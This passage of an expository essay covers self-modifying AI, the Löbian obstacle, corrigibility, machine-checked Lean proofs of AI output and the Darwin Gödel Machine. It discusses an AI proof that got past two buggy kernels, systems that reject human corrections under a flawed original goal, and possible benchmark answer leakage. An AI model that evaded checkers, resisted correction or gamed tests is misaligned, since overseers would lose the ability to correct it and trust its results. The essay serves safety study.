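A can establish the first step by reading B's code. For setting 9, the second step becomes "if *T* proves that setting 9 is safe, then setting 9 is safe". By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only if it also proves that setting 9 is safe. *T* would then be so unreliable that A could use it to justify immediately opening the valve fully. If *T* is reliable, A can't complete the argument and has to reject B, even though B follows the same rule as A.

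A can still approve simpler successors. Suppose it has proved that settings 0 to 4 are safe. It could install a program that chooses only from those five, because A can verify from the program's code that it never chooses anything else. But that program could never discover that setting 5 is also safe. The obstacle arises when the successor is meant to reach conclusions that its predecessor has not.

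Fallenstein and Soares (2014) argue in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. A Gödel machine cannot prove that a successor with the same axioms will reason reliably. It also cannot prove that a rewrite is better than no rewrite, because it cannot rule out a hidden contradiction in its axioms. If there were one, the unchanged machine could later "prove" anything, and might happen to adopt the best possible behaviour.

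An exception arises when no alternative could do better than the rewrite, even by luck. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine gets the most reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, so it can prove that it should abandon a slow set-up phase and start pressing. His optimality theorem covers only rewrites that a machine can prove beneficial, and there may be very few of these beyond such simple cases.

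### Putting a task off forever

Giving an agent more trust in its successors can cause the opposite problem. Fallenstein and Soares describe an example they call the procrastination paradox, in which an agent's goal is for a button to be pressed at any time. At each step, the agent can press the button or wait with its code unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will be pressed later, so waiting seems fine. But every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

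An agent that uses ordinary axioms avoids the paradox because it can't assume that its successor's arguments are reliable, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. A repair must give agents enough trust to approve good successors but not enough to wait forever. Switching from proofs to probabilities doesn't guarantee this, since Fallenstein found almost the same paradox in a probabilistic system.

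### Changing the axioms

The simplest repair gives each successor weaker axioms. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. *T*₁ adds the principle that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, *T*₂ adds the same principle about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, because *T*₇ includes the statement that *T*₆ is reliable. After seven rewrites the agent is using *T*₀ and can't approve another successor in this way. A higher starting number allows more rewrites, but every successor can prove less than its predecessor.

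Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising version for claims that a condition holds at every moment, provided a computer can check the condition at any given moment. For example, if a computer can simulate a tank, the claim can be that the tank has not overflowed by time *t*, for every *t*. There is an endless series of theories, each of which can prove that the next is reliable for these claims, so the agent can justify any number of rewrites. They also show how to express some comparisons of long-run reward in this form. Their method requires a computable environment, and they still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

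Stronger assumptions can also help. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, built a principle of the form "if this is provable, then it is true" into HOL4, a program that checks proofs. Their method assumes the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC) cannot prove it exists. An agent that relies on the principle therefore has to trust more than those axioms.

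### Weaver's assertibility predicate

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) tried changing what permits an agent to act. He considers an agent that builds an assistant to search for proofs. The assistant reports that it has proved *A*, the statement the agent needs before it may act. The agent knows that the assistant reasons correctly within *T*, but it cannot infer *A* from the report. It has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

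One could allow the agent to act on "*A* is provable" as well as on *A*. This solves the assistant problem but leaves others. An agent might prove that, for every day *n*, *T* can prove that the tank will not overflow on day *n*. It still might be unable to prove the statement it needs, that the tank will never overflow.

Weaver therefore adds the notion of an "assertible" statement to the logic, meaning one that has a perfect rational justification. An agent may infer from *A* that *A* is assertible, but not the reverse. Leaving out the reverse inference prevents Löb's theorem from causing a contradiction. The enlarged system can then prove that everything it proves is assertible. Weaver also adds a "box rule", which lets an agent act on "*A* is assertible" whenever it may act on *A*. The agent can now accept the assistant's report. In the tank example, it can infer from the daily proofs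 that "the tank will never overflow" is assertible, and act on that.

Weaver proved that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the system never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. People who trust those axioms therefore have good reason to accept the box rule, even though the agent cannot derive *A* itself. One drawback is that the logic drops the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

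The larger cost comes when the second agent acts instead of just reporting. The first agent then has to approve every future judgement of the second. In Weaver's solution, each agent must show that its goal is assertible to a certain degree, where a higher degree means more layers of "it is assertible that". The degrees are κ₁ for the first agent, κ₂ for the second and so on, with

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1, …

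Each agent needs one more layer than its successor, just enough to approve it. The number of layers therefore falls by one with each successor, without end, which is impossible if the starting number, κ₁, is an ordinary whole number. The equations are still consistent, because any finite number of them can hold together. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem can be solved without such nonstandard devices.

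Weaver also mentions the more practical option of letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying system, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code.

### Payor's small tiling result

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) uses a program that must answer two questions: whether it wants some chocolate, and whether it accepts another program as its successor. The first program should take the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of accepted successors.

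At first, Payor calls a program good if every such chain always takes the chocolate. The program accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor is good. It cannot accept a copy of itself, because it would have to prove that all its proofs of goodness are reliable. Applying that principle to a program that refuses chocolate would lead to a contradiction by Löb's theorem.

Payor then changes the definition so that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the same sense. A program that accepts only provably good successors meets the second condition automatically, so it can prove that its own copy is good. It also accepts the original program and every successor that the original would have accepted.

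The program has proved only that its successors will come with proofs. Somebody who believes the proofs are reliable can conclude, one successor after another, that each will take the chocolate, but the program cannot draw that conclusion itself. Payor notes that the idea is not new and calls the result brittle. For example, the program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, though most people would consider it safe.

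### How serious the obstacle is

Weaver and Payor both leave it to people to believe that the proofs are reliable. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that an agent which acts on its own proofs must already believe, outside its formal logic, that they are reliable. According to the essay, the obstacle disappears once the agent extends that belief to anyone else's proofs in the same logic.

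This is a good reply if the designers are content to keep the proof checker fixed. Because they trust the checker, they can require the system to accept any successor that has an identical one and acts only with that checker's approval. This rule would let agent A install agent B, but it would not help a system decide whether to adopt a new kind of checker or a different logic.

Another response is to settle for less than full certification. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Real agents can also search only for proofs up to a certain length, and it is unclear how much Löb's theorem restricts them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem: given a proof of "if *A* is provable, then *A*" with *k* symbols, how long might the shortest proof of *A* have to be?

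### Trust as having no wish to modify

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that such agents tile. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues sketch such proofs for agents that maximize expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability.

In Demski and colleagues' definition, one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The two agents can be the same AI system at different times. A set of properties tiles if earlier versions of the system do not prefer to make changes that would remove them from later versions.

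Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying, but a UDT agent pays anyway, because a policy of paying is worth $45 on average before the toss. It therefore doesn't need to bind itself in advance by changing its own code.

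The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, a version that chooses a complete policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. The theorem assumes fairness, meaning that only the agent's outward behaviour affects the outcome. This rules out cases such as somebody paying agents for being written in C++, which could give a Python agent a reason to rewrite itself however well it made decisions. Under fairness, any policy that includes self-modification has an equivalent policy without it. Instead of rewiring itself, a robot could pretend to do so and then act exactly as the rewired robot would. The two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

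The agent may still be indifferent. The theorem gives it no reason to modify itself, but it gives it no reason to refuse either.

The second theorem concerns UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent using it presses a red or green button, forgets which it chose, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It may therefore choose red both times and get $5 instead of $10, and an agent that foresaw this would want to rewrite itself.

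The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming coordination. Under this assumption, if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy must look at least as good when the agent considers it alone. When both fairness and coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

### What the proofs leave out

Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with both theorems. In the first, a single calculation fixes every choice, so no version of the agent really has to trust another. That calculation would also be far too large for a powerful AI system. They write that trust in the second theorem rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

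The third theorem by Demski and colleagues comes closer to what they want. The agent does not know what it will choose later, only that its choice will follow the UDT 1.0 rule. This satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, under which an agent must be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. But each self-modification may change only one later choice and may not force any further self-modification. The agent must also value its future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what the choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

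A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes that last assumption by allowing an error of up to ε in the estimate. The error doesn't grow in the conclusion, so the agent never rates a self-modification more than ε better than staying unchanged. The agent can become fully stable only if the error shrinks towards zero as it learns.

All three theorems also omit a common reason for an AI system to rewrite itself, which is to think faster or better. The theorems assume agents that already find the option with the highest expected utility, without using any time or computation. A real system cannot do this, so a rewrite that improved its reasoning might be well worth making. Demski and colleagues say that a realistic theorem has to account for limited computation, but they offer only preliminary ideas for one.

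### People trusting an AI

Demski and colleagues extend their definition of trust to people who rely on AI. In this sense, people could trust a system built to a given proposal if they would have no reason to wish it were different.

Trust in this sense is not always justified, since people might be content to leave a system as it is only because they haven't noticed its faults.

The three theorems do not cover people's trust in an AI system. Their proofs assume that the trusting agent and the trusted agent share one utility function and one set of probabilities. That is reasonable for two versions of the same system, but people and an AI system may want different things and hold different beliefs. Before the theorems could apply to people, somebody would have to show that the AI's goals were close enough to theirs, which is most of the problem of trusting it.

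### Stable goals and good goals

Even a perfect tiling theorem would establish only that a system keeps its properties, including its faults. A Gödel machine, for example, can change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. If the designers left something out of the old function, the machine has no reason to add it.

Suppose the designers of the water tank required only that it never overflow and forgot that the town needs water. A successor that closes the valve for good meets the requirement, and so does every later version that keeps it closed. When the engineers notice, they propose a corrected version that lets some water in. The correction has no benefit under the original goal and adds a small risk of overflow, so a system that judges rewrites by that goal will reject it.

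A stable goal also does not guarantee that a machine will keep requiring proofs for its rewrites. Schmidhuber points out that if a machine's task is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because doing so is an improvement by its own utility function.

Designers who might have chosen the wrong goal therefore need the system to let people correct it, a property that researchers call corrigibility. Demski and colleagues say the AI must trust people, meaning that it should not want to prevent, encourage or manipulate their attempts to modify it or shut it down. This willingness to be corrected would also have to tile, because otherwise the system could accept correction but build a successor that refuses it.

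## Machine-checked proofs of what an AI produces

A system cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable, but its users can keep the proof checker separate, where the AI cannot change it. If the AI supplies a proof with its answer and the checker confirms every step, people can accept the answer without understanding or trusting the AI, however often it rewrites itself.

The method needs a precise statement to prove. Mathematics has many such statements and some software does too, but most advice and research plans do not.

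### How a proof assistant works

No mathematician can personally check every result they build on, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". A program called a proof assistant eases this problem. Someone writes a theorem and its proof as code, and the program checks the proof down to the basic rules of logic. The proof assistant mathematicians use most is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft.

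Lean treats a statement as a type, like the types for numbers and text in ordinary programming languages, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "*P* and *Q*" is a pair, with a proof of *P* first and a proof of *Q* second. To prove that "if *P* and *Q* are both true, then *Q* and *P* are both true", one writes a small function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order. Lean checks that the first item returned is a proof of *Q* and the second a proof of *P*. If the function returned the pair in its original order, the types would not match and Lean would reject it. The proof of a famous theorem contains a vast number of steps, but each is about this simple.

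A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks proofs. Other software finds each proof and translates it into the kernel's language. That software doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs, including those written by an AI.

People used to write formal proofs by hand, which took years. AI systems began writing very long ones in 2026, as Thomas Hales recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

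| Theorem | Lines of proof code | Who wrote the code |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres | About 500,000 | People, in about 20 work-years |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions (March 2026) | About 500,000, later cut to 200,000 | AI, from a proof by mathematicians |
| Fermat's last theorem (September 2026) | 13 million | AI, in 11 days |
| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | About 17 million | AI working with a mathematician |

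### What people still have to trust

Anyone who relies on a checked proof still has to trust the checker's kernel, the axioms, and the match between the formal statement and the intended one.

The kernel is software, and it has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to "prove" any theorem. The developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report.

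Mathematicians guard against such bugs by also running proofs through a second kernel, written by someone else in another programming language. The main one is nanoda, and a week-old version of it also accepted the false proof because of its own, unrelated bug. The proof put a faulty expression exactly where Lean's kernel did not check and the old nanoda's check missed the fault. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

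Two checkers therefore offer less protection than they would if their mistakes were independent, because an AI trying to get past both will search for the rare cases where both fail. De Moura still recommends a second kernel, if both are up to date. An AI specialised in cybersecurity later found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

Mathematicians worry less about the axioms. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner which shows that a logic very close to Lean's can be translated into standard set theory with some additional assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore also be a contradiction in the strengthened set theory. The practical danger is that someone writing a proof adds an axiom, perhaps the theorem they were supposed to prove. Lean can list the axioms any theorem depends on, so this is easy to catch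 if somebody checks the list.

The match between statements causes more trouble, because no program can check it. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's last theorem. The code states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is not equal to *c*ⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, and anyone could prove its negation in a line or so. The kernel would rightly accept that proof, but a reader who saw only the theorem's name might think somebody had disproved Fermat's last theorem.

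An expert would spot this mistake at once. Other statements are much longer, because Lean's main library, mathlib, doesn't yet define everything they refer to. One version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of new code just to state. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Around 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its code proves, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. According to the post, the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. If a group were missing from the list, the theorem would be false and so impossible to prove. But a successful proof doesn't rule out every mistake, since an error can also make a theorem weaker and easier to prove.

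### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, where the sum itself no longer works. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Computers had already confirmed it for trillions of zeros, but not for all of them.

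Alpöge published a four-page explanation and about 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading the code at ten seconds a line, for 2,000 hours a year, would take one person more than 23 years, but nobody had to read it. The day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops the language, ran the code through the checker and reported "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

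The statement was comparatively easy to check. Mathematicians can write the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, using mathlib definitions that experts have already examined. A reader has to understand only what the proof proves, however long the proof is.

The check did not explain why the hypothesis is true, whereas an ordinary paper gives readers an explanation as well as grounds for belief. Alex Kontorovich, head of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that he did not yet understand the proof, but that the computer is "way pickier than I am" (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

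### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Most AI-written mathematics still comes without a complete formal proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

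About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, by Xena Project's count, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Lean's kernel catches the kind of sign error that breaks an argument, because the next step no longer follows. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company had warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought it should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

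Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the proofs Lean hasn't checked, which are more than half of the total.

Even when a theorem comes with Lean code, the code may not state the paper's main result. Xena Project found about 38 such cases among 290 theorems that came with code. Manuscript 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and the blog's author suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs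 were finished.

The post therefore sets out four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a paper. Does the formal statement match the paper's? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error? Does the proof use only the standard axioms? Does a second kernel also accept the proof? If all four answers are yes, the check is very strong evidence that the theorem is true. By mid-November nobody had systematically checked the OpenAI manuscripts against these questions, though the author knew of no reason to expect failures.

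Compiling a proof can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its proof of Fermat's last theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. The author had isolated the code before running it, because AI-written code could in theory delete a user's files.

*The Footprint Moved* reports a review by the website Artificial Wasteland of 26 of its own Lean files, using the same four questions for each. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean, and 13 statements in the site's prose overstated what the files proved. The sample is small and comes from one website.

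### When experts disagree about what a proof proves

Even the most prominent results can also have a machine-checked proof that differs from the written one. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch does not make the theorem less secure, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that no machine has checked.

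Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and a million-dollar prize problem asks mathematicians to prove rigorously that the theory exists and has a property called a mass gap. In October OpenAI announced a proof of existence. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how five outside physicists examined the roughly one million lines of Lean and checked that the formal statement corresponded to the problem. On November 10 they declared themselves satisfied, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

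The physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence. The official prize description excludes this form unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory, such as the mass gap. Neither side disputes that the kernel accepted the proof, but they disagree about whether the theorem is the one the prize requires. Somebody has to compare the Lean statement with the prize description to settle that.

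### Verified software

A program can also be formally proved correct, if somebody first writes down what it should do. The best-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel, which is unrelated to Lean's, controls what all the other software on a computer may do. seL4's developers took around 20 person-years to prove that about 8,700 lines of code behave exactly as a detailed specification requires.

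In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about 123 widely used open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, another proof assistant, checked them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a sign that such proofs are no longer too expensive for most projects.

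Claude began with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned each test into a statement about all inputs and then proved it. For 239 of these test programs, the proofs establish that the compiled code will finish normally, with no crash, memory-safety error (such as reading data outside its allotted space) or failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that this holds for inputs of less than 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them.

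Some of the bugs Claude found had escaped testing for years. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, one in an image decoder appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed bugs and then proved the corrected versions safe. Jilk's complaint that developers would need a new proof after every change to a program is therefore weaker than it was in 2016, at least for properties like these.

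The new proofs establish much less than the seL4 proof does. The seL4 proof covers everything the specification says the kernel should do, whereas an image decoder that turned every photograph into a blank square could still satisfy Claude's theorems, provided it didn't crash. The new proofs are also limited to programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of Linux. Most laptops and servers use other processors, so they run different compiled code.

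AI can prove that code meets a fuller specification when somebody can state one. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes a general-purpose AI that translated zlib, a compression library, into Lean and then proved the translation correct for every possible input. Compression is unusually easy to specify, because the main requirement is just that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The proof covers only the translation, not the original code that most computers run.

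Few programs have such a short specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that a proof about an AI-written model of a program shows only that the model meets the AI-written specification. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes writing the right specification and model. They have an interest in this conclusion because they work for a company that sells this service, but the disputes in mathematics support it. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

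### Proving which model answered

Proofs can also show which AI model produced a reply. Users of an AI service normally can't tell this, and an outside evaluator can't tell whether the public is getting the model it tested. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The provider first publishes a short code that commits it to a fixed set of weights. Each later proof shows that the reply came from those weights.

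If a system changed its weights, its replies would no longer match the published commitment to its original weights, so the people relying on the system would know that their evidence might be out of date. They would not know whether the change was for the worse, and the commitment does not cover the notes and tools around the model.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that producing a proof still takes about 72 times as much computing as running the same model normally, although anyone can check a proof in about 20 seconds. The FlashProve team used Lean to prove that its protocol is sound, but it does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

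### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2024, proposes a similar approach for AI systems that act in the physical world. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
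- a verifier, which produces a certificate, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is accurate.

The certificate can be a complete proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. As with a theorem, an untrusted AI can find the plan and the proof, while people rely on the checker.

In the earlier example of a tank with an inlet valve, the specification is that the tank never overflows. Suppose that, in the world model, the valve lets in 10 litres a minute for each step of its setting and the drain can remove at least 50 litres a minute. At settings up to 5, at most 50 litres come in each minute, which the drain can remove, so the level cannot rise. The verifier can therefore certify any controller that stays between 0 and 5, however it chooses a setting and however often it rewrites itself, as long as it can't bypass the limit.

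Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to this idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple. Its 2024 plan was to develop mathematical languages for world models and specifications, use AI to write the models and specifications and find the proofs, and test the results on practical jobs such as balancing an electricity grid. The end product would be a "gatekeeper" that allows an AI's action only if it comes with an adequate certificate. Finding proofs looked like a serious obstacle when ARIA drew up the plan, but it now looks like the most tractable part, because an AI has written 13 million lines of proof in 11 days. The plan also depends on accurate world models, and those proofs do not show that anyone can write one for a power grid.

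### Modelling the physical world

In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson attacks the whole approach, focusing on the world model. He argues that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the description it starts from. Suppose leaves clog the tank's drain, so that it removes only 30 litres a minute. At setting 5, the tank now gains 20 litres a minute, and will overflow in 20 minutes if it has 400 litres of space left. The proof contained no mistake, but the world model it relied on had the wrong drainage rate.

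A tank is about as simple as physical systems get. Dickson, like Jilk, thinks nobody can model human behaviour in the necessary detail, and he says the same of living things. Proving that a DNA-making machine will never produce something harmful would require predicting what any sequence might do inside a human body. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the system's initial state. Anyone can recheck a mathematical proof on their own computer, but somebody would have to keep inspecting a physical machine to confirm that it still matched its description.

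Defenders of the approach can answer part of this with cautious assumptions. If the world model assumes that the drain removes only 20 litres a minute, the verifier allows only settings 0 to 2, and the tank is safe even with the leaves, although less water flows. Defenders can also propose checking the assumption while the system runs, using a monitor that could close the valve whenever the drain's flow is too low. Even if the drain blocked completely at setting 5, the tank would take eight minutes to fill its last 400 litres, which should be ample time to shut a valve. Engineers already use safety margins and instruments instead of perfect models when they build bridges and aircraft.

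They can also choose a specification that avoids the hardest science. For example, it could require a DNA machine to make only sequences that an authorised laboratory has approved. Proving that the machine's software obeys this rule would need no model of the human body, but the laboratory would still have to judge, without a proof, which sequences are harmless.

These answers work best for a system with one job, whose builders know what can go wrong and have a safe state to fall back on, such as a closed valve. Dickson's objection is much harder to meet for a general system, because each new kind of task needs its own world model and specification. People could ask the AI to write those too, but they would then have to read thousands of lines of definitions and decide whether the AI had described the real world accurately. Mathematicians now face a similar task with the Hodge conjecture,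 but they have a settled body of mathematics to compare the definitions with.

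## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

Developers can test how well a rewritten system performs even when nobody can write an exact specification for a new kind of task. Several research teams have built agents that improve themselves this way. Their experiments show how much an agent can gain by editing its own code, and how the tests used to approve its edits can give misleading results.

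### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test on programming tasks.

The system starts with one simple coding agent. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, writes the code, and its weights never change. The agent has one tool for running commands on a computer and another for viewing files or overwriting them completely. The tools, the prompts and the sequence of steps are ordinary Python code, which the agent may edit.

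The system keeps an archive of working versions of the agent and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the improvement by editing a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

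The choice of parent is partly random. Each version's chance is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of working children it already has. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours versions that the system has rarely used as parents. For example, a version that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker version.

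Weaker versions stay in the archive because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better version later. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python software, scored lower than their parents.

After the system had created 80 child agents, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the Polyglot agents on the full benchmark, where the starting agent solved 14.2% of tasks and the best agent solved 30.7%. Much of the drop from 38.0% is probably because the top scorer among many versions was partly lucky. The SWE-bench score may be somewhat too high for the same reason, since it comes from tasks the system also used to rank its agents.

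The successful edits were sensible engineering. The agent gave itself a tool for viewing particular lines of a file and another for replacing a single passage. It also began making several attempts at a task and asking a model to choose the best one.

### How much the self-editing contributed

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran the system with one part removed or changed at a time.

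| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the parent is always the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, so that better coding could not lead to better editing, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where a better agent makes better edits, therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gain. That share is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and a run with the starting agent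 as editor cost about $10,000.

The archive made a larger difference. Without it, one bad edit became the starting point for all later edits, and the Polyglot score did not improve.

Some of the gains carried over to new settings. When the researchers replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The agent that evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. When the researchers ran both Polyglot agents on either of two Claude models, the evolved agent beat the starting agent by only about one point. These results all involve transfer between kinds of programming, so they provide little evidence of general ability.

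### A perfect score without a fix

The model that proposed improvements could read the benchmark's official tests for the failed task, so it could have suggested code that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues read the records and the edits and found no sign of this, and the transfer results are also evidence against it.

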